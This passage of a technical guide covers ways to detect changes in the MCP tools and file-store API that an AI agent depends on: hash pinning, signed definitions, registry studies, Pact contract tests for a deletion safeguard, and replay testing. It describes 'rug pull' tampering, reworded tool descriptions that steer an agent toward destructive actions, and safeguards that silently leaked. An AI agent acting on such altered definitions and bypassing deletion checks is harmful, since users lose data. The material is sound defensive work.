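import hashlib, json

def canonical(tool):
    kept = {k: v for k, v in tool.items() if k != "icons"}
    return json.dumps(kept, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))

def pin(tool):
    return hashlib.sha256(canonical(tool).encode()).hexdigest()
```

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Fetch every page of `tools/list` with the agent's credential.
2. Put each definition into a standard (canonical) form. JSON lets a server write the same object with its keys in a different order or with different spacing, which would change the hash. The code sorts the keys and removes the spacing between them. It keeps every field except the icons, so it also covers fields that a later edition of MCP may add.
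3. Hash the result.
4. After somebody has tested the safeguards and approved the tool, store the hash, the full canonical text, the server's address, the date and the approver's name.
5. Calculate the hash again whenever the host receives a list, before the model sees it, and also on a schedule. Many descriptions of pinning recommend a check at connection. The July edition of MCP has no opening handshake or session, so the arrival of a list is the practical equivalent.
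6. If a hash differs, or a tool has no stored hash, keep the tool from the model and refuse calls to it until a person approves the new definition.

The last step prevents a new tool such as `batch_delete` from bypassing the approval list, because a new tool has no pin. Showing the model the old, approved definition isn't enough, because the server would still process the call under its new rules.

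False alarms usually come from the second step. The code above does not sort arrays, so it raises an alert if a server lists the same required fields in a new order. Small differences between programs can also cause false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, initially counted 781 stored texts as out of date, but 34 of them were unchanged and had been miscounted because one program trimmed spaces before hashing and the other did not. The same function should calculate both the stored and the live hash.

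A failed fetch of a tool definition must not count as a match with the pinned version, and failed fetches may be common. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, a benchmark built from changing MCP servers, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 hosted servers every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. The team found these servers by keyword on one hosting platform, so well-maintained commercial servers may fail much less often.

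The server can also change between a check and a call. With an hourly check and two deletions an hour, the file-store agent deletes one folder on average before the alert. The host can instead fetch the tool list immediately before each `delete_folder` call. This adds 48 requests a day, a small load for protecting against an irreversible action, though the server could still change between the two requests.

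### Working out what changed

Suppose the developer corrects the grammar of one sentence on Monday and changes the default of `permanent` on Tuesday. The hash changes on both days, and the two alerts look equally serious. A reviewer who receives enough alerts like Monday's will start approving them unread. The stored text solves this, because a program can compare it with the new definition field by field and print the difference:

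```text
Monday   delete_folder.description
         "Delete folder at path" -> "Delete the folder at path"
Tuesday  delete_folder.inputSchema.properties.permanent.default
         false -> true
```

The set-inclusion rule for API descriptions also applies to input schemas, and it misses changed defaults there too. A comparison of tool definitions must also cover the prose, which matters more than in an API description because the model reads it and acts on it.

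Liu and colleagues examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers to collect the changes that such a comparison has to recognise. They found that 32.5% of the tools in a server's first version had changed by the latest one, and another 22.1% were gone. From the changes they derived eleven patterns, which affect the tool, its parameters or its descriptions. The table groups these patterns, with an example from the file store for each.

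| Change pattern | File-store example | Effect on a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | `batch_delete` appears | The approval list does not contain it |
| Tool replaced or merged | `manage_folder(action="delete")` takes over from `delete_folder` | The approval list and argument rule look for the old name |
| Tool removed | `restore_folder` disappears | An automatic undo step stops working |
| New optional parameter | `mode` appears beside `permanent` | The argument rule does not match `mode="purge"` |
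| Constraint changed | `path` now accepts `/projects/*` | One approval covers many folders |
| Parameter removed | `permanent` disappears | The argument rule never fires |
| Parameters reorganised | `permanent` moves into an `options` object | The argument rule looks in the wrong place |
| Description reworded | The text now recommends emptying the trash after a deletion | The agent may end the restore window itself |

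A basic field-by-field comparison reports a replaced tool as one removal and one addition. Someone has to match the two, because the new tool needs the same safeguards as the old one, so it is better to review all the differences from one server together than to send a separate alert for each.

Rewording and new tools were among the most common changes in Liu and colleagues' data, and their experiments suggest that rewording can substantially affect how well agents perform. They had Claude Opus 4.5 modify 123 working servers over several rounds, with instructions to preserve the original functions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced after three and five rounds. Another model scored how well each agent completed its task, from 1 to 10.

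| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

Scores fell by 0.96 points where the server gained a tool and by 0.81 where a tool's description changed, but by only 0.13 where a tool was removed. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, it requested all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. After the developer model added a sentence about looking up station codes, the agent searched between only two stations, and its score fell to 5. The ticket tool still accepted city names, so the old request would have worked.

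For the three models in the table, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, while malformed calls and poor tool choices did not increase significantly. An operator who watches for rejected calls would therefore see little of the increase.

These figures show that changed definitions can disrupt an agent, but not how much real updates do so, because a model wrote the changes. The team also tested the same three models on real servers, where they scored 4.1% to 12.3% lower across 86 tasks with older versions than with current ones. This is evidence that versions matter, but not that updating makes agents worse. The scores measure task completion, and none of the experiments included a safeguard.

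### Signed and versioned definitions

A pin protects only against changes made after the first approval. If somebody tampered with the definition before then, the operator pins the altered text. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposed extension to MCP, addresses this with digital signatures. The provider signs each definition with a private key, and the client uses the matching public key to check that the definition comes from that provider.

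An ETDI definition also contains a version number and the permissions that the tool needs. *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, by the security vendor SecureW2, explains that any edit requires a new signed version and that the client must then ask for approval again. SecureW2 recommends this as a defence against a "rug pull", in which someone alters a tool after a user has approved it.

For ordinary drift, the signature adds little to a pin, because a provider who changes the default of `permanent` will also sign the new definition. The version number is more useful because a reviewer can look it up in the release notes. The operator should still keep the hash. If the hash has changed but the version number has not, either the provider has broken the rules or the definition came from somewhere else, and the signature check will usually show which.

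ETDI works only if providers adopt it, and the July 2026 specification does not include it. An operator can pin definitions today without the provider's cooperation. Both methods protect the text of a definition but not the code that carries out the call, so a tool's responses can change while its definition stays the same.

### How often servers change

The best large-scale figures come from the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers publish servers, each under a fixed name. An entry contains a short description, the software packages to install and any web addresses for the server, but not the tool definitions.

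For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version, and Kraishan compared each version of those servers with the next.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one "silent" change | 40.6% |
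| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Server address moved to a different host | 4.2% (370 servers) |

A change counts as silent if the server's identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Every rewritten description meets this definition, even if the rewrite only corrects a typo, so the 40.6% is not a rate of dangerous changes. The 51.1% excludes servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, it comes to about 21%.

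The 370 moved addresses are more relevant to the file store, because calls to a new address may bypass the operator's proxy. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan advises clients to pin the host name and the hash of the installed package, and to tell the user when either changes. This is why the pinning record above includes the server's address.

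Bharti followed the registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 snapshots that covered 19,099 servers. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed in some field. If each day's changes struck servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%.

Bharti measured only 11.9% for changes in any field over 30 days. The calculation goes wrong because the same servers change repeatedly. Among the servers with enough observations, 4,652 produced all 15,805 changes, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of them. The 30-day figure for changes to the description alone was 3.3%. Three separate 30-day groups gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3% for changes in any field, so the estimate is fairly stable within this period.

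Kraishan's 51.1% and Bharti's 11.9% do not conflict, because Kraishan counted changes over up to eleven months and only among servers that had published more than once, while Bharti counted them over 30 days among all servers present at the start.

Neither study observed live tool lists. The registry holds a server description of at most 100 characters, which is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads. A developer can add `batch_delete` to a server without changing its registry entry, or reword the entry without changing a tool. An operator therefore cannot use the registry figures to estimate how often pins will fail to match. The version histories that Liu and colleagues examined contain tool definitions and suggest that change is common over a server's lifetime, but those figures don't cover a fixed period.

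### Checking every definition

Even when a few servers make most of the changes, concentrating checks on them can miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti tested this approach on the registry by ranking servers by their changes in an initial period of 44 or 60 days and selecting the top 5%. Among servers that already existed at the time of the ranking, the selection included only about 20% of those whose description later changed. Counting servers that arrived afterwards lowered the share to roughly 10%.

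Past change predicts future change to some extent. Of the servers that rewrote their description in the first half of the study, 13.8% did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 5.0% of servers in the 44-day test had any history of rewriting, so the ranking had no information about the rest. New servers have no history, and they change most. Among the servers that Bharti could follow from arrival through the tenth week, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

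Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding. However, only 56% of the scanner's findings were correct when checked by hand, and Kraishan does not claim a causal link. Frequent change may be a reason to look more closely at a server before adopting it, but a lack of recent changes is not a reason to stop checking one.

Ranking saves little effort here because comparing hashes takes almost no computation. A host that uses ten servers with eight tools each can compare all 80 definitions in a fraction of a second once the lists have arrived, and people review only the definitions that differ. If Bharti's 30-day rate held for tool lists, about one of the ten servers would need a review each month. The operator can replace that guess with a measured rate by running the pins for a month and counting the mismatches. The count should include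 read-only tools, because a new sentence in the description of `search_files` can still lead the agent to call `delete_folder`.

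## Contract tests written from the safeguard's point of view

A contract test can detect some changes behind an unchanged tool definition because it sends requests to the provider's code and compares the responses with the consumer's written expectations. The agent's developers usually write those expectations to cover what the agent needs to do its work. The safeguards need other things from the same service, so they should have their own contract.

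### From Robinson's article to Pact

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product search service with two consumers. Both checked every search result against the full schema, which required a field called `InStock`. The provider filled this field through a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system. Neither consumer used the field, but both would have rejected any result without it, so the provider could not remove it.

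Robinson proposed that each consumer check only the fields it uses and give those checks to the provider, who runs them as tests. One consumer's checks would cover the catalogue number, name and price, and the other's would add the manufacturer. The provider must then meet every consumer's expectations but may change or remove anything they don't cover, including `InStock`.

This freedom is the main benefit of the pattern, but it is a problem for safeguards. If a safeguard depends on something that no client reads, the provider has no test that protects it. The pattern can cover such things if somebody writes the expectation down, because Robinson's idea of a contract includes security policy and exchanges of several messages as well as schemas.

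Pact is the best-known tool for this. Developers at the Australian property site realestate.com.au wrote it in 2013, according to Pact's *History*. A Pact contract is a list of interactions, each with one example request and the minimum response the consumer needs.

### The cycle from consumer test to release

Suppose for now that one company runs both the agent and the file store. The cycle then has five steps.

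1. A developer on the agent's side writes a consumer test, which describes an interaction and runs the host's own code against a mock provider. The mock checks that the request is the expected one and returns the expected response. The test then confirms that the host handled the response correctly.
2. When the tests pass, Pact writes the interactions to a contract file.
3. A build job sends the file to the Pact Broker, a server that stores contracts along with the consumer's version number.
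4. A job in the file store's build fetches the contract and sends each request to the real code. Many requests need particular data, so an interaction can name a provider state, such as "folder /old exists". The provider's team writes a block of code for each state, which puts the data straight into the database. The interaction passes if the response contains at least what the contract expects.
5. Before either team releases a new version, it runs a command named `can-i-deploy`. The broker looks for a successful test between that version and every related program now in production.

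In the example in Pact's *Can I Deploy*, version 56 of a provider is in production. Version 23 of the consumer has passed against provider version 56, so the consumer's team may release it. Version 24 has passed only against provider version 58, so the `can-i-deploy` command returns a failing exit code for it.

For drift, the provider's use of this command matters more than the consumer's. If a new version of the file store fails the safeguard's contract, the release stops before anyone's folders are at risk. Few other methods give an alert that early. This one depends on an accurate record in the broker of which versions are in each environment, as Pact's *Recording deployments and releases* explains. A team will probably remember to record a new version of the host, but it could easily forget a safeguard that consists of a few lines of configuration. The provider's check would then leave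 the safeguard out.

### What loose matching lets through

A contract also states how closely a response must match the example. Pact's *Matching* describes several rules:

- An exact match requires the same value.
- A type match requires only the same type, such as text or a number.
- A regular expression requires text in a certain pattern, such as a date.
- An array rule requires at least one element and checks that every element has the right form.

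The advice is to match requests exactly and responses as loosely as possible. An unexpected field in a request body fails the consumer test, but the provider may add any field to a response. This suits ordinary clients. For example, a program that displays customer names should not fail its contract because the test database now contains a different customer.

A safeguard often depends on a field's exact value. Suppose the delete response includes `restore_until`, the last day a user can restore the folder, which the host records but doesn't pass to the model. On 1 October 2026, with a 30-day window, the correct value is `2026-10-31`. If the provider shortens the window to 7 days, the value becomes `2026-10-08`. A type match and a date pattern both still pass because the new value is also text in a valid date format, so only an exact match fails.

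A test that expects an exact date would normally fail the next morning too. The provider's team can prevent this with a provider state that fixes the service's clock at 1 October. Pact's *FAQ* suggests the same method for access tokens that expire. A cleaner solution is to have the provider add a field such as `restore_days: 30`. Pact's *Writing Consumer tests* advises that an API should supply a fact directly if consumers are inferring it from another field.

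Pact also does not support a response field that is optional or that may be "a date or null". If the provider's test data always returned null, a test that allowed either would pass without ever checking a date. The test writer has to write a separate interaction for each case, which is useful for a safeguard because a date and a null mean opposite things here.

### A contract for the file store

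The contract below uses Pact's Python library. It assumes that `restore_until` is null when the service has destroyed the folder, and that purging the trash requires the `files.admin` scope.

```python
from pact import Pact, match

pact = Pact("deletion-safeguard", "file-store").with_specification("V4")
FOLDER = "today is 2026-10-01 and folder /old exists"
AGENT = "caller has files.write but not files.admin"

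# A call that the rule allows leaves 30 days to restore the folder
(pact.upon_receiving("a deletion without the permanent field")
    .given(FOLDER).given(AGENT)
    .with_request("POST", "/folders/delete")
    .with_body({"path": "/old"})
    .will_respond_with(200)
    .with_body({"restore_until": "2026-10-31"}))

# The field that the rule reads still controls permanent deletion
(pact.upon_receiving("a deletion with permanent=true")
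    .given(FOLDER).given(AGENT)
    .with_request("POST", "/folders/delete")
    .with_body({"path": "/old", "permanent": True})
    .will_respond_with(200)
    .with_body({"restore_until": None}))

# The agent's permissions do not allow a purge
(pact.upon_receiving("a purge without files.admin")
    .given(AGENT)
    .with_request("POST", "/trash/purge")
    .will_respond_with(403)
    .with_body({"error": match.str("forbidden")}))
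```

The tests include a deletion with `permanent=true`, which the host blocks when the agent attempts it, to check whether the service still reads the `permanent` field. If the provider renames the field to `mode` and ignores the old name, a call with `permanent=false` still puts the folder in the trash, so a test of that call passes. A call with `permanent=true` deletes the folder permanently before the rename but only puts it in the trash afterward, so a test of that call detects the change.

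The consumer test should use the host's real code. It passes each delete request through the blocking rule and confirms that the rule allows the request without `permanent` and blocks the one with `permanent=true`. It then sends both requests to the mock through the host's client code that normally runs after the rule. Pact warns against using a generic HTTP client. With a generic client, the contract would describe requests that only the test makes, and the rule could change without anyone updating the contract.

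The agent's own contract is much shorter. The agent sends `{"path": "/old"}` and needs a 200 response with some text in the `status` field. The two contracts give different results for most changes that matter.

| Change in the file store | Agent's contract | Safeguard's contract |
|---|---|---|
| A call without `permanent` now destroys the folder | passes | fails: `restore_until` is null |
| `permanent` becomes `mode`, and the service ignores the old name | passes | fails: `permanent=true` returns a restore date |
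| The restore window shrinks to 7 days | passes | fails: the date is `2026-10-08` |
| A purge requires only `files.write` | passes | fails: the purge succeeds |
| The provider adds `batch_delete` | passes | passes |

The last row shows a limit of any contract made of examples. A test can confirm that a particular request fails, but nobody can write a request for an operation whose name they don't yet know. Operators still need to compare API descriptions and pin tool definitions to find additions.

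Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* explains that a contract test does not check for side effects, so this contract would pass even if the service returned the restore date `2026-10-31` but had destroyed the folder. Each interaction also runs on its own, so a contract test cannot delete a folder in one request and restore it in the next.

A test that requires an exact value will sometimes fail when a change improves the safeguard. If the provider extends the window to 60 days, for example, the date no longer matches. None of the matching rules above can express "at least 30 days". Pact's maintainers object to overly strict contracts because such contracts stop a provider's team from making harmless changes. A safeguard contract should therefore contain only the few values on which a safeguard depends. The teams can also run it in a separate build, so that they can discuss a failure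 before it blocks a release.

### Why refusals need their own contracts

Contracts usually describe requests that succeed, because those are the ones a client needs to make. The agent has no reason to purge the trash, so its contract doesn't mention purging. Pact's introduction presents this omission as an advantage, because the provider is free to change any behaviour that no current consumer uses. But if the provider lowers the permission needed for a purge, every client's contract still passes.

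When Pact's maintainers recommend testing failures, they have the client in mind. Their example is a service that rejects usernames longer than 20 characters. They advise against testing that limit, because the provider could raise it to 50 without harming any client. They recommend testing one obviously invalid username instead, since the test should cover what the error looks like and not the rule that triggered it.

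A safeguard owner needs the reason as well, because the service must keep rejecting certain requests. A refusal contract tests one such request at a time and should detect when the provider loosens its rules.

A 403 response alone doesn't prove that the permission rule works, because the service might return 403 if somebody has suspended the test account or blocked the test machine's address. The contract should therefore include the same purge from a caller who has `files.admin`, and expect it to succeed. If the scope is the only difference between the two callers and only the caller with it succeeds, the scope very probably decides the outcome. This is easy to write because Pact's *Provider states* allows the same request to have different expected responses under different states.

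Provider states can also hide a broken permission check. The same page suggests using them to set up stubs, simple stand-ins for other systems, when an error is hard to produce. If the provider's team writes a stub that always returns "forbidden" for the state "caller has files.write but not files.admin", the refusal test passes whatever the real permission rules are. According to Pact, a verifier in its Go library with no code for provider states ignores the states and logs a warning. Test tokens also expire, so teams often replace them while the test runs. The FAQ warns that any change to the request before it reaches the provider increases the chance of missing something important. The owner of the safeguard should read the provider's state code once, and ask the provider's team to remove the permission check in a test copy and confirm that the contract test fails.

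### When an outside provider will not run the contract

Most operators buy their file store from another company, which won't run their tests. Robinson limited the pattern to a single enterprise or a closed community of services. Pact's guidance advises against using the tool when the provider's team doesn't use Pact, the provider can't identify individual consumers, or test data can only be loaded through the API under test. All three usually apply to a public API. An operator can still use the same contract in other ways, but each loses some of the full cycle's benefits.

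Martin Fowler's *Contract Test* (2011) recommends that the team using a service run the contract tests itself, against a test instance of the service if there is one. The schedule should suit how often the service changes, and once a day is often enough. A failure needn't stop the team's build, but it should lead somebody to update the tests and code or talk to the supplier.

The operator can no longer put data into the database or set the clock to a fixed time. It has to create each folder through the API, which makes the tests slower and less reliable, and calculate the expected restore date from the current date. To test the refusal, it needs one test credential with the agent's scopes and another with `files.admin`. Fowler suggests checking the format of a response rather than the exact data, but this is again too loose for the restore date.

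There is no release check either, so the timing of the alert depends on when the provider updates its test environment. If the provider does so three days before production, a daily run gives two to three days' warning. If it does so only after production, the alert comes after the change is live, as it does when a description is published after the release.

**Checking the contract against the published description.** The operator can compare the contract with the provider's OpenAPI document without sending any requests. PactFlow, a commercial version of the broker, calls this bi-directional contract testing. The provider only has to publish the description. Because no one at the provider has to run the contract, there is no need to keep it short, and SmartBear's *Consumer Testing Guide* encourages teams to include as many functional tests as they like.

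Comparing the contract with the API's published description doesn't test the running service. The description may show that `restore_until` is a date, but not that the date is 30 days away. It may list 403 as a possible response to a purge without specifying who gets it. If the description is wrong, the check passes anyway. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building agents, deliberately plants sixteen defects in the deployed versions of three simulated APIs and leaves their published descriptions unchanged. In some cases, a field returns true or false where the description specifies "yes" or "no", or has a different name. In others, an operation that should finish at once returns a notice that the work is still in progress. A comparison of contract and description would find none of the sixteen. The defects are artificial, so they don't indicate how often real descriptions are wrong.

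**Provider cooperation.** Fowler also suggests giving the supplier a copy of the tests to run in its own build. The tests then run against the real code and still give early warning, so this is the best option where the operator can get it. A large customer or partner company has some chance of getting the supplier to agree. A provider with thousands of customers probably can't run contract tests for each one, though it might agree to add `restore_days` to its responses or to announce changes to the restore window in advance. The operator then depends on a promise, which may lapse when the staff who made it leave.

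Some operators are in between, because they write their own MCP server to connect the agent to an outside file store. They control both the host and the MCP server, so the full Pact cycle works between them. But many such servers forward the arguments without validating them. Pact's guidance warns about this arrangement because such a server can return the same answer whatever the request contains. A contract with the MCP server can therefore pass while the file store ignores `permanent`, so the safeguard's contract has to be with the file store itself.

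### When test and production differ

Even when the provider cooperates fully, the contract tests run against a copy of the service. The provider's team runs them in its build, on the new code with a test database and test settings. The copy may be accurate for some safeguard assumptions and useless for others, depending on whether the provider keeps the relevant fact in the code, the database or the settings.

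The default value of `permanent` is probably set in the code, so a contract test will detect a change to it. But the length of the restore window may be set per account. A test environment might keep deleted folders for one day to save space, or for 30 days while production has moved to 7. A test run in a test account also won't detect that an administrator has widened the real agent's role, or that a gradual rollout has reached the real account.

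The release check compares version numbers, so it also misses any change the provider makes to a production setting without releasing a new version. For each line of the contract, the operator should ask the provider whether the value comes from the code, a setting or the account. Assumptions that depend on settings or accounts need to be checked in production with scheduled synthetic transactions.

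Running the contract above against the live account would be a mistaken way to get this production check. If the refusal has stopped working, the test empties the trash, and the contract's deletion with `permanent=true` destroys a folder whenever the deletion works as intended. Fowler advises using a production service only when there is no alternative, and then with great care and the supplier's knowledge. The purge test should run only in an account that contains nothing of value.

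### What teams report

The published evidence covers compatibility between programs but not safeguards. *Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay* (2019), from the British government's payment service, reports that contract testing made the build process more complicated but left the team confident that any service it deployed would always be compatible with the others. "Always" is too strong, because a contract covers only the interactions that somebody has written. The confidence may still be reasonable for a team that controls all the services involved.

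Lehvä, Mäkitalo and Mikkonen presented the case study *Consumer-driven contract tests for microservices* at the PROFES software conference in 2019 (cited in *Design, Monitoring, and Testing of Microservices Systems*, 2021). A case study can show how one organisation applied contract tests, but not how many faults they would catch elsewhere. *An Empirical Analysis of Microservices Systems Using Consumer-Driven Contract Testing* examined 16 projects on GitHub and focused on four that used such tests. It was a qualitative study of how the tests fit together, so it doesn't give a detection rate either.

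The effort required is better documented. Schwarz, in *Ensuring Syntactic Interoperability Using Consumer-Driven Contract Testing*, reports that developers in a study spent most of their initial time learning the technique. Most found contract tests harder to write than unit tests, which check small pieces of code, but easier than tests of a whole service from outside. In a later trial at a company, the team that adopted the method could not persuade the other teams to join in. An outside provider would probably be even less willing to take part than teams in the same company.

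The example closest to AI agents comes from SmartBear, which sells PactFlow and publishes an MCP server that lets coding assistants use it. *Practice what you Pact* (Vaz, 2026) describes how SmartBear added contract tests to that server, covering more than 40 endpoints of the PactFlow API. SmartBear runs the tests and publishes the contract for every proposed change to the server. A release check then waits up to five minutes for the provider's results and blocks the release if they show a problem.

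Vaz presents the method as a way to handle changes in an API "you don't control", but here SmartBear controls both sides and the provider verifies the contracts. The report gives no count of faults caught or false alarms, so it shows little more than that the setup is practical for an MCP server in a company with that control.

One of its example tests covers the answer to `can-i-deploy`, including the field `deployable`, which tells the caller whether a release is safe. The test matches this field by type, so a provider that wrongly returned true instead of false, or the reverse, would still pass. Vaz matched by type, which is normal practice for a client, to avoid false failures when the provider returns different but valid data. The AI tool that helped write the tests also recommended replacing several exact matches with type matches. The same change to the file store's contract would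 replace `2026-10-31` with "any text", and the test would no longer detect a shorter restore window. A comment beside each exact value, naming the safeguard that depends on it, makes a developer or coding assistant less likely to loosen the match later.

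## Replaying recorded requests to find changes the schema does not show

In a replay test, the operator resends recorded requests and compares the new responses with stored reference responses. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to write a contract test for, even when the API description and tool definition stay the same.

### Calls that changed their effect between releases

Kim and Kang sent identical calls to an older and a newer release of each of four MCP servers. Local stand-ins recorded each call's effects or the cloud service requests it triggered, so the experiment created no real repositories or cloud resources.

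| Server | Same call, older release | Same call, newer release | Relevant tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git reference server | 2025.11.25 writes a file | 2025.12.18 rejects the call | unchanged |
| DBHub | 0.22.2 changes the database in read-only mode | 0.22.6 rejects the call | unchanged |
| GitHub | 1.3.0 creates a public repository | 1.4.0 creates a private one | changed |
| Azure | 2.0.0-beta.31 opens a resource to the public network | 2.0.0-beta.32 keeps it closed | changed |

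The Git reference server, an example server from the MCP project, has a `git_diff` tool that compares files with a branch or commit the agent names. The older release passed the agent's text to Git, so text written as an output option made Git write a file. DBHub connects agents to databases and has a read-only mode, but in its older release, a statement that assigned a value to an SQLite setting still changed the database.

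Pinning and field-by-field comparison find nothing in either case, because the model reads the same definition before and after. DBHub's read-only mode is itself a safeguard, and an operator who relied on it would have seen matching hashes while it leaked and after the fix.

The GitHub case is the omitted `private` field described earlier. In the Azure case, the newer release added an option for public network access that is off by default. Both changes altered the tool definition, so a comparison would report them if it reads the definition from the copy of the server that handles the call, which is not guaranteed. In one experiment, Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of the GitHub server behind a load balancer that picked a copy at random. Calls written from the new definition requested a public repository whenever they reached an old copy. In another experiment, a gateway kept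 the definition from version 1.4 while a rollback replaced every copy behind it with version 1.3. A hash of the gateway's stored definition would presumably not have changed.

In all four cases the newer release is stricter, so an ordinary upgrade would have made an agent safer. The harm comes from rolling back or from running both versions during a rollout. The cases are good evidence that behaviour can change while the definition stays the same, but they do not show how often an update weakens a safeguard.

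Replaying ordinary requests would not have found the Git and DBHub changes. Both Git releases give the same answer to an ordinary branch name, and both DBHub releases give the same answer to an ordinary database query. To find such changes, the stored set has to include requests that the service should refuse. These should be run against a disposable copy of the service, like the purge test in the safeguard's contract.

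### Running two versions side by side

An operator who has both versions of a server can run them side by side, send the same requests to both and compare the responses. Engineers call this differential regression testing. Both versions work on the same data on the same day, so a difference between their responses very probably comes from the software.

Patrice Godefroid, Daniel Lehmann and Marina Polishchuk applied the idea to REST APIs, the most common style of web API, in a 2020 ISSTA paper. *REST API Testing in DevOps* (Sartaj, Ali and Gjøby, 2024) describes the work as comparing historical releases and using a test tool called RESTler.

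A regression can be in the service or in its description, and a tester can tell which by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Sending requests written from the old description to both versions of the service shows whether it still handles old calls as before. Sending requests written from the old and new descriptions to the same version shows whether the description is at fault, for example because it no longer mentions a field the service requires. If the new default for `permanent` comes from a configuration file and never appears in the description, the regression is in the service alone, and only sending the same requests to both versions can reveal it.

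Sartaj and colleagues tried five automatic test tools on a healthcare system used by the city of Oslo. The system has 17 APIs with 120 endpoints, and the team tested 14 releases, some a day apart. Together, the tools found 23 distinct regressions. More than 70% of the tests that each tool generated detected no failure, and many of the failures were duplicates. The team also warns that an outside provider may block a caller that tests frequently. An operator who replays requests against someone else's production service faces the same risk, which is a reason to use a small set of requests chosen for their relevance to the safeguards instead of thousands of generated ones.

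With both versions at hand, the operator can also find where a difference begins. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for software libraries. It runs a failing test under the old and new versions of a library, records every call into the library with its arguments and return value, and ranks the calls that returned something different. In one example, a date function returns `2026-08-11` under the old version and `11/08/2026` under the new one, which also changes the output of a later function that prints the date. The tool picks out the date function because its output differs first. Similarly, if deletion in the file store becomes permanent, a replay may show differences in both the trash listing and the storage total, and the reviewer should look for the one change that explains both.

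Reading the release notes would be easier, but the same team cites an earlier study of libraries in which only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities the researchers detected were documented. The percentage for web services may be higher or lower.

### Replaying against stored responses

The provider of a hosted service usually runs only the current version, so the operator needs a record of how the previous one responded. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that works this way for MCP tools in *ProbeID*. The procedure has six steps when adapted to the file store.

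1. **Choose safe requests.** Calls that only read can go to the production service. Calls that write belong in a test account or in a copy that the operator can reset. ProbeID generates requests from the input schema by going through boundary values, listed values, and required and optional fields. Since few schemas list their permitted values, the operator should add some by hand: for each operation with a safeguard, at least one request that omits each optional field and one that the service should refuse.
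2. **Store the reference responses.** The right moment is the day on which somebody tests the safeguards. The record should contain the request, the answer, its status code, the account and the date.
3. **Remove volatile fields.** Times, request numbers and similar values change with every answer. A program puts each answer into a canonical form that leaves them out.
4. **Measure normal variation.** The operator sends every request several times before storing anything. Whatever differs between these answers is noise. Diffy, a tool that Twitter released in 2015, gets the same information by comparing two copies of the trusted version with each other.
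5. **Compare.** The program sends the requests again on a schedule and compares the canonical answers with the stored ones.
6. **Decide.** A difference larger than the normal variation raises an alert. A person then either approves the new behaviour and stores new references or treats the safeguard as doubtful.

The third step can remove information that a safeguard depends on. ProbeID drops twelve field names, including `timestamp`, `id`, `created_at` and `date`. When Chen and colleagues kept these fields in noise-free data, ProbeID identified the original tool among altered copies in 97.4% of cases, up from 95.2%, because some alterations affected only those fields.

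In the file store, the restore window appears as a date, which a careless rule would remove. Suppose the call that lists the trash returns `deleted_at` and `restore_until` for each folder. Both dates change daily, but the number of days between them should stay the same. The following code keeps that number and discards the rest of the list.

```python
from datetime import date

DROP = {"request_id", "generated_at", "folders"}

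def canonical(answer):
    day = date.fromisoformat
    kept = {k: v for k, v in answer.items() if k not in DROP}
    kept["restore_days"] = sorted({
        (day(f["restore_until"]) - day(f["deleted_at"])).days
        for f in answer["folders"]})
    return kept
```

The result contains `[30]` while every folder in the trash has a 30-day window. If the provider shortens the window for new deletions to 7 days, the result will contain `[7, 30]` after the agent's next deletion. The request only reads data, so the operator can send it every hour with the agent's credential.

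A program can check whether two answers are identical or measure how much they differ. ProbeID's graded measure gives each changed value a difference of 1 and averages over the fields of the answer, so one changed field out of five gives 0.2, while an exact comparison gives 1. The exact comparison is more sensitive on tools whose answers never vary, but one overlooked volatile field makes it useless. Chen and colleagues added ten volatile fields whose names were not on the list and had each method pick the original tool out of five with the same description. The exact comparison was right in 8.3% of cases and the graded one in 95.0%.

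Grading can miss small changes in long answers. In a test on a server that returned 40 records, one changed field produced a difference of only 0.002. If the trash holds 200 folders and one has lost its restore date, an average over the whole answer will barely change. The code above avoids this by reducing the list to the one fact that matters.

### How many requests to send

Suppose a change affects a share *s* of all requests, and the operator picks one request at random. It misses the change with probability 1 − *s*. If the operator picks *m* requests independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*, so the chance that at least one meets the change is

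1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

Solving for *m* gives the number of requests needed for a chance *p*:

*m* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *s*).

| Share of requests affected | Chance that 32 requests meet the change | Requests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 81% | 59 |
| 1% | 28% | 299 |

Chen and colleagues tested the formula by comparing a live tool that adds two numbers with a copy that gave wrong sums for about 30% of inputs. They ran 30 trials each with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 random requests, and the check detected the difference in 27%, 50%, 70%, 93% and 100% of trials, respectively. The formula gives 30%, 51%, 76%, 94% and 99.7%, which is close for so few trials.

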